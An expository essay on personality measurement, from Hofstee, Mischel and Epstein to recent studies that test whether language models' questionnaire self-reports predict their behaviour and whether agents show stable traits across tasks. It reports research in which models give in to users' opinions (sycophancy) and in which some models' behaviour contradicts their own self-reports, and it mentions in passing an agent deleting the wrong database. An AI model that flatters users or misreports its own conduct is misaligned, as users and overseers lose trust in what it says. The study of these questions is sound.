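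The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and often they aren't. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* mentions that a person's intelligence, appearance, family and neighbourhood, among other things, could sway observers. If all of Ana's acquaintances are prejudiced against people from her street, averaging their ratings preserves the prejudice. Suppose fifteen judges' ratings correlate at 0.60, but half of that correlation comes from shared prejudice. The formula still gives a reliability of 0.96, although only 48 per cent of the variation in the averaged ratings reflects what the people being rated are like.

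Observers can clearly all be wrong about someone's personality. If Ana is slightly deaf and everyone at work takes her silences for rudeness, she isn't rude. Hofstee's definition seems to rule this out, because it defines personality by joint judgement. Hofstee could say that colleagues who haven't noticed Ana's deafness don't know her well. This is a fair answer, but it requires some standard for knowing Ana other than agreement about her.

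Saucier and Srivastava (2012), in *What Makes a Good Structural Model of Personality?*, describe a more moderate position. Observers pick up real characteristics of the person, but their own purposes affect what they notice and how they describe it. Saucier and Srivastava borrow a comparison with a car's reliability, which buyers care about and can check against the repair record, although it is not a part under the bonnet. On this view, acquaintances' joint judgement is a good way to measure personality, though it can be mistaken.

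### What observers miss

The main objection to relying on observers is that part of a personality may be private. Ana may dread every party she goes to but chat cheerfully, so her friends call her relaxed. If personality includes characteristic feelings, her friends have missed part of it. Many psychologists go further and assume that if personality lies within the individual, the individual is probably the best expert on it. Saucier (2010) mentions this assumption in *Structure of social effects* but declines to adopt it.

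A defender of observers can reply that lasting dread usually shows somewhere. Ana may leave early, cancel at the last minute or confide in her sister, who is one of the people who know her well. Ana can also be one of the judges, so that the average includes her private knowledge and the other judges' ratings reduce the effect of her errors. This reply works if personality is a pattern of behaviour, but it works less well for feelings, because a fear that someone hid from everybody for decades would still be an important fact about that person.

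People's descriptions of themselves overlap only partly with other people's descriptions of them. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, the correlations between the two in older age ranged from 0.26 to 0.48. These correlations don't show who is right, since the two sides may know different things. Wiedenroth and colleagues therefore split the ratings statistically into three parts: trait, which self-reports and informant reports share; identity, which appears only in self-reports; and reputation, which appears only in informant reports. This seems wiser than letting either side alone define personality.

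*Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) reviews a large meta-analysis in which other people's ratings often predicted academic and job performance better than self-ratings did. Family and friends were more accurate than co-workers, even though co-workers see a person often. Intimacy seems to matter more than time spent together, which is a problem for applying Hofstee's rule to a chatbot.

### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

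*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) describes one of the most careful versions of the method. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Each prompt contained one statement, such as "I value cooperation over competition", and a scale from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate").

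Serapio-García and colleagues didn't have the models write their answers, but calculated the probability each model assigned to "1", "2" and so on as the next piece of text, and counted the most probable option as its answer. Each statement came in a fresh prompt, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. To score a trait, researchers average the answers to its statements, after reversing the answers to statements that describe the trait's opposite. Agreement with "I am quiet", for instance, lowers the extraversion score.

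A single set of answers can't show whether a test works, so the researchers varied the prompts. They used every combination of 50 short self-descriptions, five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the scale, 1,250 in all. The prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched the self-description, such as one of an animal-shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli. Each model gave 523,750 answers across all the tests.

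Models further trained to follow instructions answered much more consistently than models without that training. Serapio-García and colleagues measured consistency partly with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers to statements about the same trait rise and fall together, and negative when they tend to contradict each other. The medium-sized version of Flan-PaLM, a Google model trained to follow instructions, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The PaLM model of the same size without this training ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, depending on the trait.

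The high values of Cronbach's alpha could come largely from the number of statements. In its standard form, alpha is the Spearman–Brown formula with statements in place of judges, so it rises as statements are added. The long questionnaire has 60 statements per trait, which would give an alpha of 0.91 even if every pair of statements correlated at only 0.15.

The agreement between the two Big Five questionnaires is a better sign. Their scores for the same trait correlated at an average of 0.90 in GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM, but at about zero in Llama 2 models without instruction training. The scores were also related to scores on the other tests roughly as they are in people. For example, higher agreeableness went with lower aggression.

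Serapio-García and colleagues also used prompts to set the traits. The prompts described a character with adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative" and qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely", which gave nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. Scores on the other traits stayed relatively stable. The prompts also changed the social media posts that the models wrote.

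These results show that a good model can play a described character consistently across many questions. They are weaker evidence about the assistant character, because every prompt in the validation study gave the model a self-description to match. Almost all the evidence also compares one questionnaire with another, so a model could do well just by reproducing patterns in how people describe themselves. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the skills a model uses to follow instructions and understand language also help it imitate personality.

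Scenario tests are designed to get closer to behaviour than self-ratings do. In TRAIT, which Lee and colleagues published in 2025, the model reads about an everyday situation and chooses one of several possible responses. The model does not rate its own character, but its choice is still a statement about what it would do.

Other researchers doubt that the questionnaires measure the same thing in models as in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites two such studies. Salecha and colleagues found that models shift their Big Five answers towards what is socially desirable, much as people do. Sühr and colleagues found that models' answers don't reproduce the factor structure of human answers, which is how individual questions group into traits. Without that structure, a score of 4 for extraversion may not mean the same for a model as for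 Ana. Serapio-García's results don't refute this, because the main analyses took the five scores as given and compared them across questionnaires.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

The obvious check is to see what a model does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-trained models the 44-statement questionnaire, a second one about self-regulation, and four kinds of task adapted from psychology:

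- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, so turning over more cards is riskier.
- To measure sycophancy, the researchers ask about a moral dilemma, then ask again with a user's opposing opinion attached, and note whether the model changes its answer.
- Honesty here means calibration. The model answers factual questions, some of them about invented things, and rates its confidence twice.
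- For implicit bias, the model pairs names associated with different social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words.

In people, traits are known to correlate with behaviour of this sort. For example, extraverts take more risks, and agreeable people are more inclined to give in. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. That is well above the 5 per cent or so expected by chance, so answers and behaviour weren't wholly unrelated. But only 52 per cent of the significant links ran in the same direction as in humans, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the human findings did not predict the direction of a link. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 per cent of its links in the human direction.

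When Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply but sycophancy barely changed. A persona that stressed self-regulation changed the models' questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on how they played the card game. Training also mainly changed the self-reports. Assistants described themselves more stably than versions that had only had the first stage of training, and as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, which is how a developer would like them to sound. So even a trait score that stays the same on repeated questionnaires may be a poor predictor of what the model will do.

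There is a reasonable defence of the models. Broad traits don't predict single actions well in people either, and Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual correlation at no more than about 0.20. Han and colleagues also gave the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations. Perhaps most people would nearly fail the same test, and the questionnaire was never meant to predict single actions.

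### Specific questions and separate conversations

Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Han's, tested this defence on 11 models and the same four kinds of task. They compared Big Five questions with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, in which attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control lead to an intention, and the intention leads to action. The Big Five questionnaire had the model rate "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the planned-behaviour questionnaire named the specific behaviour, asking whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

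The researchers ran each model 54 times per task, varying the system prompt, the seed that controls random sampling, and the temperature, which sets how random the word choice is. They also used two versions of each questionnaire, built around contrasting policies such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. In the first experiment, the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, without being told to act consistently.

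Answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks. For Big Five scores, the correlation was no higher than 0.07 on any of these tasks. Only three of the 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait showed a significant correlation, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

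The average of 0.40 leaves out implicit bias, where the correlation was −0.59; including it lowers the average to 0.25. Models that declared a stronger intention to sort words without bias then showed more bias. Kocielnik and colleagues regard this as expected, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. The correlation also varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had reported.

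It isn't surprising that specific questions did better. Asendorpf (2016), in *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, argues that broad traits are useful for describing and predicting people but not for explaining them, because the narrower things questionnaires measure usually lie closer to the causes. But specific questions require a separate questionnaire for every behaviour, and an intention about one card game is hardly a personality trait.

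Giving a model the questionnaire and the task in one conversation creates another problem, because its answers become part of the prompt for the task. A model that has just answered questions about playing carefully may play carefully because the questions raised the topic. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the system prompt and other settings the same.

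| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | How well behaviour matched between the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The two middle columns give the correlation between answers and behaviour. Most of the correlation remained for honesty, but it disappeared for sycophancy and was small to begin with in the card game. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive correlation overall, while the largest Qwen model's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

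The last column helps to explain the pattern by showing whether runs with the same settings produced the same behaviour when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. For implicit bias they almost always did, presumably because training had fixed the associations. For sycophancy, behaviour with the questionnaire was unrelated to behaviour without it, and in a few models it nearly reversed. Yet the models' answers about sycophancy were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two set-ups, so the questionnaire must have been acting as a hint about how to behave.

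Honesty is therefore the best case for a self-report that reflects something lasting in the model. Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because the two honesty policies weren't opposites, which ruled out one of their checks. Giving the models 30 personas usually made their answers more stable between conversations, but no model regained a correlation it had lost, and the correlation for honesty dropped to 0.38.

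The comparison with humans is loose, however. A human correlation of 0.47 means that people with stronger intentions than others act on them more. Kocielnik and colleagues mainly calculated correlations within each model, from run to run, which is more like following Ana for 54 days and asking whether she talks more on the days when she feels talkative. Han and colleagues also fitted their statistics to one model at a time. A model that was equally agreeable on every run would have a perfectly stable trait, but its agreeableness couldn't correlate with anything. Finding out whether models that describe themselves as cautious are more cautious than other models would require comparing models with each other, and 11 or 12 models are too few to do that well.

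The failure of the Big Five therefore doesn't rule out broad differences between assistants that a questionnaire could detect. But a company that wants to know whether its assistant will give in to users can't learn this from an agreeableness score. It would do better to present the assistant with users who are wrong and count how often it gives in. Such observation is expensive with people, but a short text task for a language model costs little more than a questionnaire, so there is much less reason to settle for self-report.

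### Who knows a language model well

Under Hofstee's rule, we would ask the model's acquaintances instead, but it isn't obvious who they are. One candidate is someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year. That user has seen a lot of behaviour, but often of one kind, such as help with spreadsheets, and under one system prompt. The developer may also have replaced the weights during the year without changing the product's name. Developers' own testers see the model in stranger and more varied situations and can compare versions, but they are few and their employer has an interest in the answer.

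Users have an advantage as judges because there are millions of them and many of their errors should be independent. But users also read about these products, and a reputation for being preachy or flattering can spread before anyone checks it. In a study by Zou and colleagues, cited by Huang and Hadfi, chatbots' self-reports correlated only weakly with users' perceptions of them. Hofstee's definition of personality would make the users right by definition. If we don't accept it, the weak correlation shows only that at least one of the two measures is poor.

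Huang and Hadfi used language models as the acquaintances. They created 100 characters, all played by GPT-4o, each with a name, an age, a gender and a set level of every Big Five trait. Each character had 15 observers, also played by GPT-4o: five friends, five relatives and five colleagues. Each observer talked through five everyday scenarios with the character, then rated it on a 50-statement questionnaire. The character also rated itself.

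The characters' self-reports correlated with their instructions at between 0.93 and 0.97. The observers' averaged ratings correlated with the instructions at about 0.85 for four traits and 0.55 for openness. The higher correlations don't mean the self-reports were more accurate, because when a character filled in the questionnaire, its prompt contained the trait adjectives but not the conversations, so it could repeat its instructions.

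Ratings by people who read the conversations were a better test. For agreeableness, these ratings correlated at 0.85 with the observers' ratings and at 0.63 with the self-reports. The figures were 0.42 and 0.22 for neuroticism, and 0.48 and −0.25 for openness. The self-reports matched the human ratings slightly better on extraversion and conscientiousness. The human sample was small, and the comparison favoured the observers because their ratings and the human ratings were both based on the conversations, while the self-reports were not. Still, the conversations were the relevant evidence if the question is how the characters behaved.

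Adding observers improved the ratings until there were about five to seven of them, but hardly improved them after that. Huang and Hadfi liken this number to the handful of people in a person's closest circle. The early plateau may simply reflect strong agreement among the observers, which were 15 copies of the same model. By the Spearman–Brown formula, going from seven to fifteen judges whose ratings correlate at 0.30 should still raise reliability noticeably, from 0.75 to 0.87, whereas extra judges add little when agreement is already strong.

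Some of the disagreement didn't average out. The observers rated the characters 0.91 points more agreeable on the five-point scale than the characters rated themselves, a gap of more than one standard deviation. In people, the corresponding difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Huang and Hadfi suspect that later training, which rewards models for pleasing users, has biased the self-reports. But the same training could have made the observers' ratings too high. Or the observers could be right, because a model trained to be helpful may play a disagreeable character too politely. Correlations can't decide between these explanations, since they show only whether two sets of ratings put the characters in a similar order, not whether either set is too high or too low overall.

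Averaging the ratings of such judges reduces only the errors that differ between them. Each observer had different conversations with the character, so the effect of one unusually tense conversation should average out. A bias built into GPT-4o won't, because all 15 observers share the same weights. If the model rates characters as more conscientious when they give long answers, every observer will do so, whether the prompt calls it a cousin or a colleague, and the 15 ratings will be closer to one judge's ratings of 15 sets of conversations than to the ratings of 15 separate judges.

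Using judge models from different developers should help, but perhaps only to a limited extent. Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests, and Sun and colleagues found that training on another model's output passes on its manner. Such models may also share blind spots as judges, and a high correlation among their ratings would then be misleading in the same way as agreement among Ana's prejudiced neighbours. To detect this, researchers have to compare the ratings with those of people who have seen the same behaviour, or with a measure that needs no judge, such as the number of cards turned over by the model being rated. Adding more of the same judges would not reveal the problem.

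## Consistency across situations

Counting the cards a model turns over in a card game shows how boldly it plays that game, but not whether it is bold in other situations. Psychologists have argued for nearly a century about whether people who are honest, talkative or careful in one situation tend to be so in others.

Everyone in this debate accepts that people behave differently in different situations. In *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, David Funder distinguishes absolute consistency, which means acting the same all the time, from relative consistency, which means keeping the same rank relative to other people. A trait requires only relative consistency. For example, if Ana and Ben both talk less in a meeting than at dinner, but Ana talks more than Ben on both occasions, their talkativeness is relatively consistent.

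Researchers measure consistency by observing a group of people in two situations and correlating the two sets of scores. If they score how much people talk, for example, the correlation is close to 1 when the people who talk most in one situation also talk most in the other, and close to 0 when how much someone talks in one doesn't predict how much they talk in the other.

### Children who cheated on one test

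Hugh Hartshorne, Mark May and their colleagues reported the first large study of this kind in *Studies in the nature of character* (1928). They gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal at no apparent risk. A child might mark their own test paper with the answer key at hand, or report their own score in an athletic contest.

Hartshorne and May found that many children who were honest on one test were dishonest on another, and that the average correlation between two tests was only a little above 0.2. They concluded that honesty is mostly a set of separate habits, each tied to its own circumstances.

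Psychologists kept looking for general traits anyway. Mischel later said that researchers since Hartshorne and May had assumed personality would appear as a stable ranking of individuals on dimensions such as conscientiousness or sociability.

### A ceiling of 0.30

In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel reviewed four decades of this research and argued that the correlations rarely exceeded 0.30, whether researchers correlated a trait measure with behaviour or behaviour in one situation with behaviour in another. Some later writers put the limit at 0.40. The weak correlation between situations is the more serious threat to the idea of a trait, because a poor questionnaire could explain why trait scores predict behaviour badly but not why behaviour in two situations is hardly related.

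A correlation of 0.30 can be expressed as right and wrong guesses. Suppose 200 people fill in a sociability questionnaire and then go to a party. Half of them count as high scorers, and half count as talkative at the party.

| | Talkative at the party | Quiet at the party |
|---|---|---|
| 100 high scorers | 65 | 35 |
| 100 low scorers | 35 | 65 |

The correlation in such a table is the difference between the two proportions in a row, 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Someone who guesses that every high scorer will be talkative and every low scorer quiet will be right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who guesses by tossing a coin.

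This presentation makes the correlation look strongest, and it applies when both measures have only two values. If both are scores that follow a bell curve, and the researcher splits each in the middle, a correlation of 0.30 yields only about 60 per cent right guesses. Squaring the correlation makes it look smaller still, because the questionnaire accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

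Whether 65 per cent accuracy is good enough depends on the decision. Funder calculates that a test with a correlation of 0.40 is 70 per cent accurate. He thinks an employer could save money by using such a test to choose whom to put through an expensive training programme, and cites a survey in which some kinds of test predicted job performance with an average correlation of 0.41. But the same accuracy would be little use to parents who need to know whether a particular babysitter will turn up on Saturday.

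Situationists also concluded that situations must matter more than traits, and that people make a basic mistake when they explain each other's behaviour by personality.

The first of these conclusions doesn't follow from the correlations. If everyone in a study goes to the same party, the party's average effect is the same for all of them, so it can't produce any of the differences between them. The 91 per cent of variance that the questionnaire doesn't explain must have other sources, such as chance, errors in the questionnaire, and the different ways in which individuals respond to parties. To show that situations are powerful, researchers have to change the situation and measure whether behaviour changes.

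Funder defends everyday judgements with the lexical hypothesis. This is weak evidence, because languages also have many words for luck and omens. Trait words show that people find it useful to talk about traits, which Mischel never denied.

### Averaging over occasions

Seymour Epstein published the best-known reply in 1979. He argued that a single act is a very poor measure of a person because a headache or a late bus can affect it. Psychologists shouldn't judge conscientiousness by one missed deadline, just as they wouldn't judge intelligence by one exam question. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, a paper from the 1980s, summarises the reasoning: the factors that influence single responses average out over many occasions.

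The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement, with occasions in place of judges. If single acts correlate at 0.20, the average of ten acts has a reliability of

10 × 0.20 / (1 + 9 × 0.20) = 2.00 / 2.80 ≈ 0.71

A person's average over ten acts would therefore correlate at 0.71 with their average over ten more. In real data, people's average behaviour over a few days often correlates at around 0.90 with their average over a different few days. Hartshorne and May's own results also look much more consistent when one combines several tests of honesty.

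The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't remove the limit Mischel described. The last column below gives the correlation between the average of several past acts and a single new act.

| Acts averaged | Correlation with an average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The last column never rises above 0.45, the square root of 0.20, however many past acts are averaged, because averaging them doesn't reduce the noise in the new act. So Epstein changed what a trait is supposed to predict, from a single act to an average of many, but he didn't refute the claim that single acts are hard to predict.

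Funder considers this change legitimate because someone choosing a flatmate or an employee wants to know how that person will generally behave, and rarely cares about a single day. This seems right for most uses of the word "conscientious". It is less convincing when one act can do great harm, as when a pilot who is usually sober flies drunk once.

### Putting situations on the same scale

Funder and Daniel Ozer offered a different reply in 1983. Situationists had compared traits with an imagined standard in which the situation explained nearly everything. But social psychologists usually reported whether an experiment had a statistically significant effect, and seldom expressed the size of that effect as a correlation. Funder and Ozer therefore converted the results of several famous experiments into correlations.

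Being in a hurry made people less likely to help someone in distress, an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.39. The presence of other bystanders also reduced helping (0.38). In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where an authority told participants to give another person electric shocks (which were fake), the victim's isolation had an effect of 0.42 on obedience and the authority's proximity had an effect of 0.36. The size of a payment had an effect of 0.36 on how much people changed their attitudes.

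These results are famous, and ordinary ones are smaller. The W. W. Norton chapter cites a 2003 review in which the typical effect of a situation in social psychology experiments was 0.21, with about two thirds of the effects between 0.06 and 0.36. For comparison, the chapter gives a correlation of only −0.34 between a weather station's height above sea level and its average daily temperature, although higher places are well known to be colder.

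This refutes the claim that situations are obviously stronger than traits, but it doesn't establish that the two are equally strong, because the size of either effect depends on what the researcher compares. Milgram might have found a larger effect if he had moved the authority further away, and a fire alarm would change behaviour at a party more than any seating plan. Likewise, a trait will seem to matter more in a study that includes both hermits and politicians than in one that includes only psychology students. The size of an effect also doesn't show whether its cause is known. The experimenters assigned people to situations at random, so they know that the situation caused the difference, whereas a correlation between a trait score and behaviour leaves the cause open.

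### Consistency for some people only

Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested in 1974 that the correlations were low because studies mixed two kinds of people. Some people are consistently friendly or consistently unfriendly, and for them friendliness is a real trait. Others are friendly in some situations and cold in others, so the word doesn't describe them well. If the correlation is 0.50 in the consistent half of a group and 0.10 in the other half, it can be 0.30 for the whole group, which isn't accurate for either half.

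The idea is close to Allport's view that a trait that describes one person may not describe another. Bem and Allen made the idea testable by asking people how consistent they were on a given trait and comparing the correlations across situations for those who said they were consistent with the correlations for those who said they varied.

The results since then have been mixed. Biesanz, West and Graziano report substantial evidence that such questions help to identify people whose self-descriptions agree with other people's descriptions of them, but they also note that in 1984 William Chaplin and Lewis Goldberg failed to replicate Bem and Allen's findings. Agreement between descriptions is also not the same as consistent behaviour, since Ana and her sister may agree that Ana is friendly because they have talked about it.

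A more basic problem is that people's answers to the question itself are unstable. Greaner and Penner (1982), in *The reliability and validity of Bem and Allen's measure of cross-situational consistency*, asked people about their consistency twice and found a quite low correlation between their two answers. If the question sorts people differently each time, it can't be used to identify a lasting group of consistent people. Such a group may still exist, but a researcher would have to observe each person in many situations to find it, because some people will look consistent by luck in only a few observations.

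### Stability is not consistency

Mischel and Philip Peake answered Epstein in 1982. They accepted that averaging makes behaviour look more stable over time, but denied that this shows consistency across situations. In their research on students' conscientiousness, a student might reliably do the reading for a course and just as reliably leave a bedroom messy. Averaging over more weeks would produce excellent measures of both behaviours, but it wouldn't make the two measures agree.

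Behaviour can be more consistent within a situation than across situations, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 10 per cent of the variance in single acts comes from general differences in conscientiousness, 20 per cent from differences specific to a situation (such as always doing the reading), and 70 per cent from chance. Two acts then correlate at 0.30 in the same situation, where they share the first two parts, and at 0.10 in different situations, where they share only the general part. Averaging ten occasions in each situation reduces the chance part from 70 to 7 and leaves the other two unchanged.

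| | One occasion | Average of ten | Average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same situation, different times | 0.30 | 30 / 37 ≈ 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Different situations | 0.10 | 10 / 37 ≈ 0.27 | 0.33 |

The top row supports Epstein's defense of traits, but the bottom row shows that the defense is only partial. The values in the bottom row stay low because the situations really differ, and averaging over more data can't remove that difference.

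Epstein's method yields higher correlations across situations if one averages over situations as well as over time. In the same example, an average of one act in each of ten situations would correlate at 10 / 19 ≈ 0.53 with an average from ten other situations. That is a respectable correlation, and the average measures something real about the person. Mischel objected that averaging also discards the variation specific to particular situations, which he later made the basis of his own theory of personality.

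Mischel and Peake also used the distinction to explain why people believe in traits. Friends who see Ana only at dinner find her talkative every time and conclude that she is talkative everywhere. This explanation is plausible, but *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* objects that there had been too little research on consistency across situations, especially in natural settings, to settle the matter.

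By 1999, Hampson described personality research as popular and personality testing as profitable, despite Mischel's "seemingly devastating" critique. Profits are not evidence that traits are broad, but the replies to Mischel support a modest view of traits. General differences between people exist, but they explain a small part of any one act and become visible only in averages over many occasions and situations.

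### Eighty models at work

The same kind of evidence now exists for AI agents, language models that carry out a task in steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 records of agents performing tasks, released by the creators and users of 21 public benchmarks. Each record contains what the agent wrote and did at every step.

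Many of the records were unusable because they were too short, contained only the final result or came from specialised models. Zhao and colleagues also needed runs from each model on more than one kind of task, so they dropped 49 of the 129 remaining models. They then took at most 30 runs from each combination of model, kind of task and harness (the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and returns the results). This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses, covering 12 kinds of task, including programming, web browsing, office work and customer dialogue.

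They described each run with 318 features. Of these, 107 are linguistic, such as the percentage of pronouns or polite words, and come from a program that counts words in standard categories. The other 211, which they call functional, describe what the agent does. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read all 947,383 steps, picked out up to three short quotations from each and assigned them to categories such as planning, reasoning and executing. The functional features record how often each category occurs, which categories occur together, which follow which, and whether they come early or late in the run.

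Runs on different tasks aren't directly comparable. A harness may tell every model to write a plan before it acts, and a model that happens to use this harness often would then look like a keen planner. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated each feature as a sum:

feature = overall average + task + harness + model + remainder

The researchers estimated all the parts together and subtracted the task and harness parts from every run. If one harness raised the share of steps in which agents write plans by 20 percentage points, for instance, they would subtract 20 points from every run with that harness. They excluded harnesses that only one model had used, because any difference could come from either the model or the harness. In the sum for Ana and Ben, subtracting the task and harness parts corresponds to removing the situation's effect on everyone. The researchers didn't remove interactions,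 such as a model planning a lot only when it writes code, so these remain a possible source of inconsistency.

### From 318 features to 79

A feature then had to pass three filters to count as a trait. To test stability, Zhao and colleagues randomly split each model's runs on each kind of task into two halves and correlated the halves' averages. After the Spearman–Brown correction for the smaller number of runs in each half, the correlation had to reach 0.70, a conventional minimum for reliability.

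Zhao and colleagues tested consistency by comparing two kinds of task at a time. For each pair, they correlated the models' averages on one kind with their averages on the other, using only models that had done both. They then averaged the correlations over all pairs. Psychologists had used this measure since Hartshorne and May, who studied children given different chances to cheat. Zhao and colleagues required an average correlation of at least 0.30 because human correlations rarely exceed that.

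The last filter was an intraclass correlation of at least 0.10, meaning that at least a tenth of the remaining variation lay between models.

| Filter | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 318 |
| Stability within a kind of task | 0.70 | 179 |
| Consistency across kinds of task | 0.30 | 118 |
| Differences between models | 0.10 | 79 |

Sixty-one features were stable within a task but did not carry over to other tasks. Mischel and Peake found a similar pattern in people. A model can search the web in a consistent way that does not predict how it handles a customer.

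Linguistic features passed much more often (48 of 107) than functional ones (31 of 211). The W. W. Norton chapter reports that people's expressive behaviour, such as how loudly they talk or how much they gesture, is likely to be more consistent than their goal-directed behaviour. A model's phrasing may likewise depend less on the task than its actions do. However, some functional features describe sequences of rare actions, and these could have failed simply because there were too few examples to measure them well.

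Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis to reduce the 79 features to six dimensions, two functional and four linguistic.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before it acts | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
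| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader ("we", "please") | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6 27B |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The factors are narrower than their names. "Talkative" has nothing to do with how much a model writes, and a polite model can count as "responsible" in this sense even if it deletes the wrong database.

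The researchers repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time, to see whether the result depended on any one of them. The two functional factors reappeared almost unchanged every time. The linguistic factors were also fairly robust, except for the absolutist factor, which changed substantially without the programming tasks and disappeared without the dialogues.

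### What the models reported about themselves

The factors had almost no relation to the models' scores on a Big Five questionnaire. Across all combinations of factor and trait, the average size of the correlation was 0.11. The correlation was 0.07 between the "energetic" factor and extraversion, and 0.12 between the "planful" factor and conscientiousness, though one would expect the scores in each pair to rise together. Models with a high "responsible" score reported slightly less agreeableness (−0.20), although one would expect more. No correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

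The studies by Han et al. and Kocielnik et al. were too small for this comparison between models, and self-reports also do poorly in this comparison.

This result is less conclusive than it sounds. The reported significance levels imply that the comparison included about 65 models. With that many, a measured correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true value from about −0.18 to 0.31, and Zhao and colleagues give 0.30 as the usual figure for people. The data therefore can't exclude a correlation as strong as the usual human one for extraversion or conscientiousness, though they are evidence against one for agreeableness. The behaviour measured is also narrow, and even a perfect extraversion score would not necessarily predict how often a programming agent writes "Great".

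### How much the result shows

Zhao and colleagues kept only features that were stable, consistent and different between models, so the 79 they kept were bound to look like traits. That a quarter of the features passed is still evidence of consistent differences between the models, because if the models didn't differ at all, the halves of their runs would not correlate and practically nothing would pass. But many of the 79 are near-duplicates, such as the percentages of articles, determiners and function words, so 79 is not a count of separate traits.

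The labels are the weakest part of the study. To check them, one person labelled 56 steps from eight runs, and these labels were compared with GPT-OSS-120B's. Agreement was 0.30 overall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the two categories that define the functional factors. The model marked planning in 22 of the steps, and the person marked it in 11.

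Random labelling mistakes would only blur the differences between models, and the features would then fail the stability filter. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can pass every filter. If GPT-OSS-120B labels phrases such as "Next, I will" as planning, a model that often uses them will appear planful in every task whether or not it plans, so the planful factor would be another measure of style.

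The labels may also depend on what a model writes down. Nearly every OpenAI model scored below average on planfulness, but some of their planning may be missing from the records because OpenAI has usually withheld its models' full reasoning. Missing reasoning can't fully explain the low scores, since GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate stage of hidden reasoning, also scored low.

Mischel's figure of 0.30 came largely from single measurements of behaviour, whereas Zhao and colleagues correlated averages over many runs. Epstein showed that averages correlate much more strongly than single acts, even if the underlying tendency is the same. In the invented example about students, averaging ten occasions raised the correlation between situations from 0.10 to 0.27. Correlations above 0.30, including those of the 35 out of 79 features that exceed 0.50, therefore do not by themselves show that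 the machines match human consistency.

The intraclass correlations allow a fairer comparison, because each can also be read as the expected correlation between two single runs of the same model. It is 0.30 or less for 67 of the 79 features that survived selection. One run of an AI agent is thus about as poor a guide to its next run as one act of a person is to the next act, which doesn't make the models less consistent than people. Epstein's lesson applies to models too, and one bad session gives a user very little evidence that a model is careless.

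The published scores allow an accidental check of the profiles' reliability because Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, once with a release date in its name and once without. The researchers apparently failed to merge the two entries. On five of the factors, the entries are between 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations apart, whereas two random models typically differ by about 1.1. On the absolutist factor, they are three standard deviations apart, further than most pairs of unrelated models. The profiles are therefore informative but rough, and the absolutist scores are best ignored.

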